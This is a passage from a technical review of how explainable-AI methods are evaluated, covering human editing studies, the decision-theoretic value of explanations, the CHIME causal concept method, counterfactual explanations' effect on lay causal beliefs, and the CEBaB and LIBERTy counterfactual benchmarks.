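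It is unclear whether participants learned anything more general. About a fifth of their edits involved words from the lists, both in training and at test. They may simply have memorised the lists, and online participants could have copied them down. Someone who understood that the model associates family and travel companions with fakes would also expect "cousin" to push the prediction towards fake, even if the word wasn't on the lists. Researchers could add a test phase that forbids all 40 words and check whether the group keeps its advantage.

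As with the sliders, participants could also flip the label by trial and error. The control group could do the same, so trial and error can't explain the differences between groups. But a flipped label alone is weak evidence of what a participant knew beforehand. Scoring only the first edit to each review would measure that knowledge better.

### When an explanation makes no difference

A null result can mean that an explanation contains no usable information or that people fail to use the information it contains. The record of edits helps somewhat to distinguish the two. With LIME, 67% of first word substitutions replaced a word in the most strongly highlighted fifth, compared with about 20% if people had chosen at random. Participants therefore paid attention to LIME, but editing the words it highlighted reduced the classifier's confidence less than editing those highlighted by the other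 BERT explanations. The problem was probably the highlights. With the linear model, the explanations did contain usable information, and participants used it well while they could see it. Once it was gone, they had trouble remembering it or applying it to new reviews.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a general method for separating the two possibilities. They treat an explanation as a signal that helps someone make a decision. There is an unknown state s, such as whether a review is fake, and the person chooses an action a, such as flagging it, which earns a score u(a, s). An ideal user knows how often each signal occurs with each state and always picks the best action. With a signal V, the ideal user's expected score is

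R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E[u(a, s) | V = v] ]

and without any signal it is R(∅) = max over a of E[u(a, s)]. The difference, R(V) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from the signal alone.

Suppose half of 100 reviews are fake and each correct answer scores 1. Without a signal, the ideal user expects an average score of 0.50. If an explanation highlights the word "my" in 40 of the fake reviews and 15 of the genuine ones, the ideal user can call the highlighted reviews fake and the rest genuine, which gives 40 + 35 = 75 correct answers, or 0.75. Participants who score 0.52 without the highlights and 0.53 with them have failed to use most of the information. But if the highlights appear in 26 fake and 25 genuine reviews, the ideal user scores only 0.51, and nobody should expect participants to improve by relying on them.

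Guo and colleagues also measure how much an explanation adds to what people already know. They give the ideal user the participants' unaided answers and calculate how much adding the explanation raises the score. If participants already flag exactly the reviews that contain "my", highlighting the word adds nothing, even though it is worth 0.25 on its own. Finally, they measure the behavioural value, which is the actual difference between participants' scores with and without the explanation.

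They show that explanations can't help an ideal user who already has the full input and the model's prediction, because a program computes the explanation from these two things. Explanations can therefore help people only by making information easier to extract.

### The deception data again

Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2019), which had used the same collection of hotel reviews. Participants in that study judged whether a review was actually fake, not what the model would predict. They were right 51.1% of the time without help, 61.9% when they saw the label from a model with 87% accuracy, and 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the ten words the model weighted most heavily.

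In the reanalysis, an ideal user could get 40% to 50% as much value from either heatmaps or similar example reviews as from the full text. Without explanations, participants' answers captured only about a fifth of the full text's value, so they had a lot of room to improve. Heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 and examples raised it by 0.08, compared with seeing the label alone.

But heatmaps that highlighted random words also raised it, by 0.07. Lai and Tan had found that both kinds made people follow the model's label more often, on 78.7% of reviews with real heatmaps and 73.4% with random ones. When a model is right far more often than its users, anything that makes them trust it will improve their answers. Most of the 0.10 gain may therefore come from trust, and only about 0.03 from what the highlighted words conveyed. Better answers on a task like this are weak evidence that people understood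 why the model gave its label.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.01. People are good at this task, and most of the explanations added almost nothing to their own judgements, so a pilot study without explanations could have predicted the null result.

In a third demonstration, participants had to tell whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. Descriptions of the model's three most important sparse autoencoder features contained nearly all the information an ideal user could exploit, but they improved participants' accuracy by only 0.02. However, the participants were simulated by another language model.

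The calculations for text are approximate. Almost every review is unique, so an ideal user could look up each answer and score 100%. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues group similar reviews and explanations into clusters. They warn that participants should then see the clustered versions too, because otherwise they might score above the calculated upper limit, but Lai and Tan's participants had seen the original reviews.

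The method doesn't transfer directly to the editing experiment. An ideal user already knows what each highlight means, while Arora and colleagues' participants had to learn this in training and apply it after the highlights were removed. A simple program could provide a benchmark for the training phase by deleting or replacing the most strongly highlighted words in each review and recording the drop in the classifier's confidence. If the program did well with LIME's highlights, the fault would lie with the participants.

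### Does live access to the model help?

Every group in the editing experiment, including the control groups, could query the model, so the results don't show how much query access contributes. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, come closer to testing this. Their 42 participants predicted bicycle rentals with the help of a deliberately flawed model and plots of how each factor affected its output. One group had a chat assistant that could run the model, and the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups lost this help before the test.

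Participants in the two groups did equally well. On average, they answered 48% of questions about the model correctly (guessing would give 20%) and found 33% of its weak spots (guessing would give 17%). These results are preliminary and come from a small sample, and participants made only modest use of the available help. People can't learn much from access to a model if they rarely query it. The editing task may have produced so many queries because every change to the text counts as one.

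Other recent studies let participants keep this access throughout. In *SimXAI* (2026), participants asked a chat system questions such as "What if the glucose was 50?" and gave 227 correct answers, compared with 138 with an older system, TalkToModel. The new system was better at supplying answers, but this doesn't show that people could predict the model without it. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let 24 people edit a picture through menus and watch the prediction and explanation change. Because its explanations were mock-ups, the study could explore how people like to interact with a model but not whether they learned what a real one relies on.

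Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 participants to flip a neural network's prediction by changing one attribute of a wine or a mushroom, without live feedback on the prediction. Some had learned about the network from a list of weights and others from a decision tree. For wines, people who had learned from weights succeeded in 43.6% of trials, compared with 26.8% for those who had learned from the tree. For mushrooms, the difference was not significant.

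The tree gave exact thresholds, and participants who used it made smaller changes, probably because they moved the value just past the threshold. But both kinds of explanation were approximations of the network, matching its predictions on 90% of the examples shown, and the network's thresholds could lie elsewhere. Someone could therefore apply the tree correctly and still fail, because an explanation that predicts most outputs can be wrong about where they change. Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants' reasoning, and their results suggest that larger changes would have succeeded more often. With live feedback, a participant whose change fell short would have seen this at once and moved the value further.

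## CHIME: from crowd annotations to a causal graph of concepts

The wines and mushrooms in the last experiment came with a list of attributes that participants could change. Photographs don't have such a list, so in CHIME, a method by Biswas and colleagues, crowd workers supply one. The method then estimates how much each attribute affects an image classifier's label. The aim is to answer questions such as whether the label would still be "kitchen" if the picture had no chair.

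### From highlighted patches to named concepts

CHIME starts by using SmoothGrad to make a saliency map for each photo. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the photo and averages the resulting maps. Crowd workers then list candidate concepts, because a highlighted patch can't show whether an object, its colour or its shape matters.

In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) had asked crowd workers to name what such patches show, so that researchers could analyse statistically which concepts go with which labels. CHIME adapts this by giving workers separate fields for an object's name, colour and shape. They can also name a part, such as the head of a spoon. Workers can choose suggested words or type their own. The researchers then correct the spelling and merge some of the colours. "Light green" becomes "green" and "yellowgreen" becomes "yellow", but "olive" stays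 separate.

Each concept becomes a variable that is 1 for photos in which a worker named it and 0 for the others. A photo with a 0 may still contain the object, because a worker may not mention a bed outside the highlighted patches. The maps show which pixels mattered for the label the classifier chose, so the label affects which concepts the workers record. However, CHIME's analysis assumes that influence runs only from the concepts to the label.

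### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. CHIME can draw these arrows from a template based on common sense. In this template, an object affects the label both directly and through the colours and shapes in the picture.

An invented set of 200 photos shows the roles that a variable can play in such a graph:

| Contents of photo | Photos | Labelled "bedroom" |
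|---|---|---|
| Bed and blue | 70 | 56 |
| Bed, no blue | 30 | 12 |
| Blue, no bed | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 8 |

The bed is a confounder, meaning a common cause of two variables, here blue and the label. The classifier assigns "bedroom" to 66 of the 90 photos with blue (73%) and 20 of the 110 without (18%). This difference of 55 percentage points exaggerates the effect of blue, because photos with blue more often contain a bed. Among photos with a bed, it assigns that label to 80% of those with blue and 40% of those without. Among photos without a bed, the shares are 50% and 10%. Blue therefore adds 40 points in both groups.

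In general, the effect of a concept X on the label Y is

effect = average over Z of ( E[Y | X = 1, Z] − E[Y | X = 0, Z] )

where Z stands for the confounders and E for the average value of Y.

A mediator lies on the path from a cause to its effect. Blue is a mediator between the bed and the label, because beds add blue to the photo. To measure the bed's total effect, the researcher must not hold blue fixed, since that would remove the part of the effect that goes through blue. The classifier assigns "bedroom" to 68 of the 100 photos with a bed and 18 of the 100 without, so the total effect is 50 percentage points.

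The label is a collider, meaning a common effect of two variables, because both the bed and blue affect it. Selecting photos by their label distorts the relationship between the bed and blue. Across all 200 photos, blue appears in 70% of those with a bed and 20% of those without. Among the 86 labelled "bedroom", blue appears in 82% of those with a bed and 56% of those without, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to about 27.

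Biswas's master's thesis, which describes the CHIME experiments in more detail, gives an example of why these distinctions matter. A classifier that has learned to associate white with "bathroom" may assign that label to a photo of a white bed. An explanation that names the bed as the cause would be misleading, because the colour produced the label.

CHIME can also derive the arrows from the annotations by pairwise causal discovery. For each pair of variables, an algorithm checks which one looks more like the cause of the other. It assumes that if X causes Y, the distribution of Y has a similar shape for every value of X. But with two yes-or-no variables, any table of counts is compatible with an arrow in either direction, so the result depends entirely on that assumption. For photos of fish slices (kitchen spatulas), the algorithm inferred that round, oval and rectangular shapes cause the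 colour green, a result the thesis describes as difficult to interpret.

### Direct and indirect effects

With the template, CHIME describes the classifier by two linear equations:

y = a · object + b · colour + ξ₁

colour = c · object + ξ₂

Here y is the label, coded as 1 for "bedroom" and 0 for anything else, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ stand for all other influences. The invented photos give a = 0.3, because a bed adds 30 points when the colour stays the same. They also give b = 0.4 for the effect of blue on the label, and c = 0.5, because blue is 50 points more common in photos with a bed. The bed's effects are then:

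- direct effect: a = 0.3
- indirect effect, through the colour: c × b = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2
- total effect: 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5
- mediated share: 0.2 / 0.5 = 40%

Biswas and colleagues use the same formula for the share, but describe the indirect effect as the effect of the object "when a mediating concept is present". Taken literally, this means the effect of the bed in photos that contain blue. That effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the direct effect, so the mediated share would be 50% in any model of this form, even if colour had no influence on the label. The shares plotted in the thesis range from about zero to 30%, so the software probably used the standard calculation.

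The equations can also answer what-if questions about a single photo. Suppose a classifier gives a photo of a blue bed a 0.9 probability of being a bedroom. The equations predict 0.8, made up of 0.1 for a photo with neither feature, 0.3 for the bed and 0.4 for blue. The remaining 0.1 is this photo's ξ₁. To estimate the probability if the bed were not blue, the researcher removes the 0.4 and keeps the rest, including ξ₁, which gives 0.5. The paper presents answering such questions as CHIME's final step, but according to the thesis, the project did not implement that step.

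### Interventions that nobody carried out

In a causal graph, intervening on a concept deletes all the arrows that lead into it, because the experimenter now sets its value. CHIME applies this idea to the graph and estimates the effects by linear regression on the annotations, rather than by removing the bed from a photo and running the classifier again. According to the thesis, most of the interventions are hypothetical and the researchers did not change the images.

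The estimates therefore describe causes only if the graph is right and includes every confounder. If blue bedding usually comes with pillows, and no worker names the pillows, the estimated effect of the colour would include the effect of the pillows. Recolouring the bedding and rerunning the classifier would expose this mistake.

Statistical methods for non-experimental data are valuable in medicine because researchers can't order people to smoke. Biswas and colleagues argue that controlled experiments can also be expensive or infeasible when explaining AI models. Clean edits to photographs are hard to make, but the researchers had the classifiers and could run them on any picture. The thesis proposes a randomised trial as future work, with an object inserted into a random selection of photos and the others left unchanged. That would test the causal claim more directly than a regression,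 and the annotations would still be useful for deciding which objects to insert.

### Which planted biases CHIME found

Biswas and colleagues tested CHIME on two networks, the large Inception V3 and the much smaller SqueezeNet. They trained a version of each on four sets of photos, for a total of eight classifiers:

- kitchen utensils with a typical colour for each label;
- silhouettes of utensils, which leave only the shape;
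- insects in scenes where other objects are more prominent;
- ordinary photos of utensils, with no planted bias.

Every classifier had three possible labels, either "dinner cutlery", "fish slice" and "teaspoon", or "ant", "bee" and "mantis".

Fifty-eight crowd workers produced 565 annotations of 275 images. Only one worker annotated each image, so the study can't show whether others would have named the same things. If the images were split equally, each classifier had about 34, or 11 per label. This is very little data for estimating the effects of dozens of concepts. Some of the estimates are impossible, such as the presence of a dog increasing one classifier's probability of "mantis" by 1.27, or 127 percentage points.

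For Inception V3 trained on the coloured utensils, the template method gave these results:

| Label | Planted colours | Five strongest concepts, with effects |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner cutlery | Black background, bronze cutlery | Bronze (0.74), black (0.32), knife (0.22), butter knife (0.20), brown (0.18) |
| Fish slice | Green background, silver and black utensil | Spatula (0.48), blue (0.47), guitar keychain (0.40), gold (0.30), fish knife (0.22) |
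| Teaspoon | Yellow background, silver utensil | Teaspoon (0.62), green (0.46), yellow (0.43), spoon (0.39), bronze (0.22) |

CHIME found both planted colours for dinner cutlery and one of the two for teaspoons. It found none of the three for fish slices, but it did find blue, which came from a few exceptional photos that the researchers had added as noise. The keychain is understandable, because some of the fish slices look like one.

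Green ranks above yellow for teaspoons, although the researchers had planted green for fish slices. The thesis attributes this to an olive background in the teaspoon photos, but its list of planted biases assigns olive to fish slices and yellow to teaspoons. If the list is right, green, the second-strongest "cause" of "teaspoon", is the background color of a different class.

The successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers trained most of the classifiers to 95% accuracy but, unlike Sixt and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues, did not check that they relied on the planted colours. A classifier could have recognised dinner cutlery by its shape. A regression could still have linked black to the label if the workers mentioned it, because most of those photos had a black background. Testing the classifier on a teaspoon photographed on black would have shown whether the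 background changed the prediction.

The silhouettes are a useful check because they contain no colour differences for a classifier to learn. Yet 10 of the 15 strongest concepts for Inception V3 trained on silhouettes are colours, including dark goldenrod for dinner cutlery and khaki for teaspoons. Only two of the 15 are planted shapes, "rectangular" for teaspoons and "square" for fish slices. The workers may have seen the original photos or described the colours of the heatmap, but in either case the regression treated the colours as causes.

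For the insect photos, the thesis counts any prominent object other than the insect as a recovered bias, so a camera or a bicycle listed as a cause of "bee" is a success. This test is almost impossible to fail because nobody specified in advance which objects the classifier had learned to use.

### Tests on new images

Biswas and colleagues also tested whether the strongest concepts for a label would lead the classifier to assign that label to new photos. They took the five strongest concepts for each label, searched the web for ten images of each, and gave these 50 images to the classifier. On average, it assigned the expected label to 34% to 41% of them, depending on the causal discovery method and the kinds of concept included. The expected label was among its top two for 68% to 74%.

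The second set of figures is close to chance, though the paper describes it as a significant jump. With three possible labels, guessing would place the expected label first 33% of the time and among the top two 67% of the time. Favoring one label doesn't change these averages. A classifier that always answered "teaspoon" would be right on all the teaspoon images and none of the others, which still averages 33% over the three labels. The best average results, 0.41 ± 0.08 and 0.74 ± 0.05, are only 1 and 1.4 standard errors above chance. Inception V3 trained on the ordinary photos scored 34% and 67%, almost exactly chance.

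The low scores provide hardly any evidence that the concepts are causes, but they don't prove that the explanations are false. A small training set can make a classifier unreliable on web images, and a real cause of a label may be too weak to produce it alone.

A second test, which the paper calls causality verification, compares the strongest concepts with the weakest:

P(label | image of a top-five concept) > P(label | image of a bottom-five concept)

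If CHIME's ranking is informative, this should usually be true. The averages were:

| | Inception V3 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 43% | 57% |
| Pairwise discovery | 37.5% | 49.8% |

The paper calls these percentages of images, but the inequality compares two rates, so it can't be true or false of a single image, and it is unclear what the researchers counted. If the ranking were random, the top five would beat the bottom five at most half the time, and the four averages are scattered around 50%.

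The results were worst for Inception V3 trained on the coloured utensils, the classifier for which CHIME had found both dinner-cutlery colours. In six of its eight settings, the inequality held 0% of the time. The thesis attributes this partly to the image search, because a search for "colour green" returns charts with many colours. This explanation is plausible, but a better test would have used the researchers' own utensil photos and changed only the background.

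The third test measured coherence, or whether similar photos have similar explanations. For each pair of similar photos, the researchers compared the two sets of annotations by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both sets. Most averages were around 0.2, which may reflect the workers' vocabulary more than the classifier. If one worker writes "teaspoon, silver, oval" and another writes "spoon, silver, round" about nearly identical photos, they share one of five distinct words, for a similarity of 0.2. The automatic pairing of photos was also poor. In a manual check of 45 pairs, 34 matched in colour but only 16 showed similar objects.

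People did not judge the finished explanations in any of these tests. The crowd workers' hypotheses about what might matter provided the vocabulary for the explanations, but the workers never saw the causal graph, predicted a label from it or said whether it made sense. We therefore still don't know whether CHIME helps anyone understand a classifier. A forward simulation test using the list of effects would be a simple first step.

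### Causes in the picture and causes in the classifier

The template mixes two kinds of arrow. The arrow from an object to its colour describes what tends to appear in photographs, while the arrow from the colour to the label describes how the classifier behaves. Common sense is a reasonable guide to the first kind but not the second, because a classifier may use cues that no person would consider.

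*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) separates the two more clearly by placing the image between them. Concepts such as "car" or "night time" cause the image, and the image causes the classifier's output, so a fixed classifier depends on the concepts only through the image. Researchers have full access to the step from image to output because they can run the classifier. Only the step from concepts to image requires assumptions about the world.

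The mediated share depends on both the classifier and the collection of photos, which is easy to miss without this separation. In the bedroom example, c = 0.5 because blue is more common in photos with beds. In a new collection where blue was equally common with and without beds, c would be zero. The bed's total effect would then fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and the share mediated by colour from 40% to zero, even though the classifier had not changed.

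Researchers can avoid assumptions about the world by intervening inside the network. Four years before CHIME, *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) trained autoencoders on a network's activations and treated the compressed values as concepts. The possible paths of influence between these concepts are known because the network's structure is known. The method changes the concepts' values and estimates the effect on the output, but people would still have to name the concepts.

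### Later methods that combine concepts with causal models

More recent methods handle the two kinds of cause in different ways. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) describes CMIC, a framework by Yao and colleagues that ranks concepts by discovering their causal relationships with a model's predictions. This is close to CHIME's goal.

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) goes further by generating altered images. In one example, a classifier labels portraits as young or not, and a causal model describes how age is related to other concepts. Setting "young" to 0 in the causal model makes grey hair and glasses more likely, so the altered portrait can include both. The classifier then labels the new image. The framework distinguishes the person's age in the causal model from the age group the classifier predicts, because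 the classifier can be wrong. The results depend on assumptions about the world, and different kinds of probabilistic model gave different numbers.

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) needs no assumptions about how concepts influence one another. It treats the classifier as the causal model and individual pixels as independent causes of its output. In one example, a classifier misses a tumour in a brain scan, and the method searches for approximately the smallest change to the scan that would produce the label "tumor". This is an actual intervention on the classifier's input, but a set of changed pixels is not a concept. A clinician still has to interpret it, much as CHIME's crowd workers had to interpret saliency maps.

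### When an explanation of a model changes beliefs about the world

People who read explanations can confuse the two kinds of cause as well. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) distinguishes the rule a model follows, the correct rule for the task, and the model's errors, and notes that people's intuitions about the task influence their ideas about all three. An explanation of the model can in turn influence people's beliefs about the task.

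In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with 93 people who advised a fictional friend, Tom, on how to increase his salary. For each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected it to go with a high salary, how confident they were, and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more. The recommendation measured beliefs about causes, since someone may expect people in penthouses to earn a lot without believing that renting one would increase a person's pay.

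A control group answered the questions without hearing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also received a counterfactual explanation for every factor. For example, they read that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

People who saw the explanations gave higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). The prediction alone made no significant difference. The two AI groups also did not differ significantly in how strongly they expected the factors to go with a high salary. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed beliefs about causes and not just about which factors predict salary. About 30 people per group may have been too few to detect a modest difference in expectations, but a second experiment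 with larger groups had the same result. The explanations had no significant effect on recommendations about the degree or the choice between the public and private sector, probably because participants already thought these mattered.

The second experiment, with 271 people, tested a remedy. Half of the participants in each group read a note saying that a factor can be correlated with a high salary without causing it. For those who saw explanations, the note added that the explanations described correlations the system had found. Participants who saw explanations and read the note gave significantly lower recommendation ratings than those who saw explanations without it (p = 0.01), and their ratings no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction.

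This is an encouraging result for such a simple remedy, but participants saw a reminder of the note before they answered the questions. The reminder strongly suggested which answer the researchers considered correct, so some participants may have lowered their ratings for that reason. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect would last without the reminder. Salary was a familiar topic, and Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to influence people at least as much on topics they know less about.

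The note's wording could create a different misunderstanding. The explanations also described what caused the system's output, not only correlations. In the fictional scenario, owning an office plant would have changed the prediction but not Tom's salary. A clearer note would state both facts. The experiments asked only about salaries, so they don't show whether participants who read the note still understood what the system's prediction depended on.

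## Human-written counterfactuals as the reference for concept effects

CHIME estimated the effects of concepts from unaltered photos. A more direct test is to change one concept and run the model again. For example, to measure how much bad service lowers a model's rating of a restaurant review, researchers need the same diner's review of the same meal with good service. That review doesn't exist, but people can write it. Researchers can then check whether an explanation method correctly predicts how the model's output changes.

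### How crowd workers edited the reviews

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking website OpenTable. Crowd workers then edited the reviews. Each edit aimed to make the opinion of one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, make it negative or remove it, while leaving everything else unchanged. For example, a worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

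Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. The majority label matched the label the edit was meant to produce for 99% of the edits. At least three of the five raters agreed on the number of stars for 88% of the texts.

An edit pair is two versions of a review that differ only in the label of one aspect. In pairs where the label changed from negative to positive, people's ratings rose by an average of 1.84 stars for food, 0.98 for service, 0.93 for ambiance and 0.72 for noise. The predictions of BERT, trained on such reviews, rose by 1.90, 1.42, 1.27 and 0.75 stars. Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned. However, the effect of service on BERT's predictions is about 45% larger than its effect on people's ratings, though the averages may not cover the same reviews.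 An explanation of BERT should report the effect of service as 1.42 stars, even if 0.98 is closer to what diners think.

### The effect and the error

The individual concept effect is the model's output for the edited text x′ minus its output for the original text x:

effect = N(x′) − N(x)

Here N gives one probability for each star rating, so the effect is a list of five numbers. In this invented example, a worker has edited a review that praises the lobster but complains about a rude waiter:

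| Probability of | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rude waiter | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Edited, friendly waiter | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Effect | −0.05 | −0.15 | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.30 |

The expected rating rises from 3.15 to 4.15 stars. Averaging such effects over many pairs gives the causal concept effect, which describes how better service generally changes the model's predicted rating.

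To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues have it predict the effect without seeing the edited text. The method's error is

error = average over edit pairs of distance(measured effect, predicted effect)

They use three distances. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two effects. It is 0 if they are the same, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposite. The size difference compares only the lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors. The Euclidean distance depends on both direction and size. Suppose method A predicts 0.4 times the true effect in the lobster example, and method B predicts the true effect with every sign reversed:

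| | Cosine distance | Size difference | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Method B | 2 | 0 | 0.89 |

### Simple baselines against concept-based methods

For BERT with five star ratings, the errors were:

| Method | How it predicts the effect | Cosine | Size | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Compares the review with a real one that has the desired aspect labels | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
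| S-Learner | Imitates the model using only the four aspect labels, then changes one | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Conditional expectation | Takes the average difference between reviews with the two labels | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| INLP | Removes information about the aspect from the model's activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CausaLM | Trains a version of the model to ignore the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
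| TCAV | Measures how the output changes along a concept vector | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit for the output among concept vectors | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random | Subtracts one random list of probabilities from another | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Abraham and colleagues included matching as a simple baseline, and it outperformed most of the more elaborate methods. TCAV predicted the direction of an effect no better than chance. Its error in effect size was also so close to its Euclidean error that its predicted effects were probably near zero. If so, always predicting no change would give a Euclidean error of about 0.8, and only S-Learner clearly improved on that.

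The comparison puts TCAV at a disadvantage. A TCAV score describes a set of inputs, so Abraham and colleagues used the sensitivity for each review instead. They trained each concept vector to separate reviews that express an opinion of the aspect, good or bad, from reviews that don't. A vector for "service" therefore doesn't distinguish praise from complaints, and TCAV makes the same prediction whether the editor changes a review to praise the service or removes the mention of it. Matching and S-Learner, by contrast, both took the specific change as input. The result is good evidence against this adaptation of TCAV, but a vector that separated good service from bad might have done better.

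### Training on the edited pairs

None of these methods learned from the edits. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, several of whom had worked on CEBaB, trained a second network, P, on pairs of reviews to predict how the original model, N, would react to a change (*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, 2022). On ordinary reviews, P learns to imitate N's output. For a pair, it receives the original review and a marker for the change, such as "service becomes positive", and learns to reproduce N's output for the other review. After training, P can predict the effect of the same change on a new review that nobody has edited.

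Another version of P has no marker. While it processes the original review, the researchers overwrite part of its internal state with the state it computes for an unrelated review with good service. P is still trained to reproduce N's output for the edited review. Since only the overwritten state carries information about the change, training pushes P to represent service in that part of its internal state.

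Wu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on CEBaB for both versions. They obtained such results with human-written pairs and with pairs of real reviews that matched on all but one aspect. Training therefore didn't require people's edits, although the test still relied on them. P also predicted star ratings about as well as N, so Wu and colleagues suggest replacing N with P. An explanation based on P is true of N only as far as P has learned to imitate N, and the replacement would remove this weakness.

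### What the edits may change besides the concept

Writers can change more than the named concept. Abraham and colleagues print the pair "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". The dataset records this as a change in ambiance from negative to unknown, and the majority rating rises from one star to five. But the edit reversed the reviewer's whole verdict, so a model that ignored ambiance would still react strongly. The validation couldn't reveal this because workers labelled only the four aspects, which don't include the general verdict.

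The edits also reflect what the writers and labellers mean by a concept. In another pair, "The food was average" counts as negative because three of five labellers thought so. Writers with the same understanding may still express it with different force. In 176 cases, the dataset has two edits of the same review with the same goal. The majority ratings of the two edits differ by at most one star in most of these cases. Abraham and colleagues consider this a minor problem, but one star is about the average effect of changing the service from bad to good.

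Differences between writers partly cancel out in an average over many reviews, but not in the error, which is calculated separately for each review. It would be useful to run the model on both edits and measure the distance between its outputs. We shouldn't expect any explanation method to predict the effect much more accurately than one human edit predicts the effect of another.

Cost is a smaller objection for short reviews. The 12,790 edits cost about $3,200 at $0.25 each, and the star ratings cost about $2,600 at $0.35 per ten texts. Validating the aspects cost extra. Longer texts with more concepts would take much more work, because a writer would have to keep every detail consistent.

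### Generating the text from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human writers with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The method starts with a structural causal model, which is a causal graph with an equation that calculates each concept's value from its direct causes and a random noise term. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses these values. It also receives a persona, with details such as hobbies or family anecdotes, and a template that sets the structure of the text.

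To produce a counterfactual, the program keeps all the noise terms, sets one concept to a new value and recalculates every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template, with random sampling switched off because the new text might otherwise have a completely different story.

The equations for job applications show how a change spreads. Suppose an applicant is in the middle age group (1), and the experimenter changes her education from a bachelor's degree (1) to a doctorate (3). In each of the first four equations below, the last number is an invented noise term. The noise for quality is zero. The program rounds the results to whole numbers.

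| Concept | Equation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + 0.2 | 1.0 → 6–10 years | 1.6 → 11–25 years |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.25 × age + 0.45 × education − 0.15 | 0.55 → medium | 1.45 → medium |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status − 0.3 | 0.2 → no | 0.6 → yes |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) − 0.3 | 0.0 → no | 0.45 → no |
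| Quality | 0.3 × (education + experience + volunteering + certificates) | 0.6 → potential hire | 1.8 → recommended |

The new statement therefore describes a doctorate, more experience and voluntary work. The quality rating isn't part of the text, because the classifiers have to predict it.

Toker and colleagues built three datasets in this way, with texts of 310 to 350 words on average:

| Dataset | Text | Label to predict | Pairs |
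|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post in a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 |

In the disease dataset, the label comes first in the causal graph. The disease causes the symptoms, and the classifier has to infer the disease from them.

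### Whether an explanation ranks effects correctly

Some explanation methods give importance scores on an arbitrary scale, which makes their distance from a measured effect hard to interpret. Toker and colleagues therefore introduced order-faithfulness, which tests only whether a method ranks two changes to the same text correctly. Let e₁ and e₂ be the measured effects of the changes, and m₁ and m₂ the method's scores for them. Then

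order-faithfulness = share of labels for which e₁ − e₂ and m₁ − m₂ have the same sign

Suppose the measured effects of a doctorate and a certificate differ by −0.15, −0.05 and +0.20 for the three quality ratings, and the method's scores differ by −3, +1 and +2. The signs agree for two of the three ratings, so order-faithfulness is 0.67, compared with an expected 0.5 for random signs.

The study explained five models. Three had learned the tasks from the generated data, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o received only instructions. The error below is the mean of the three distances used for CEBaB:

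| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general text similarity | 0.49–0.51 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

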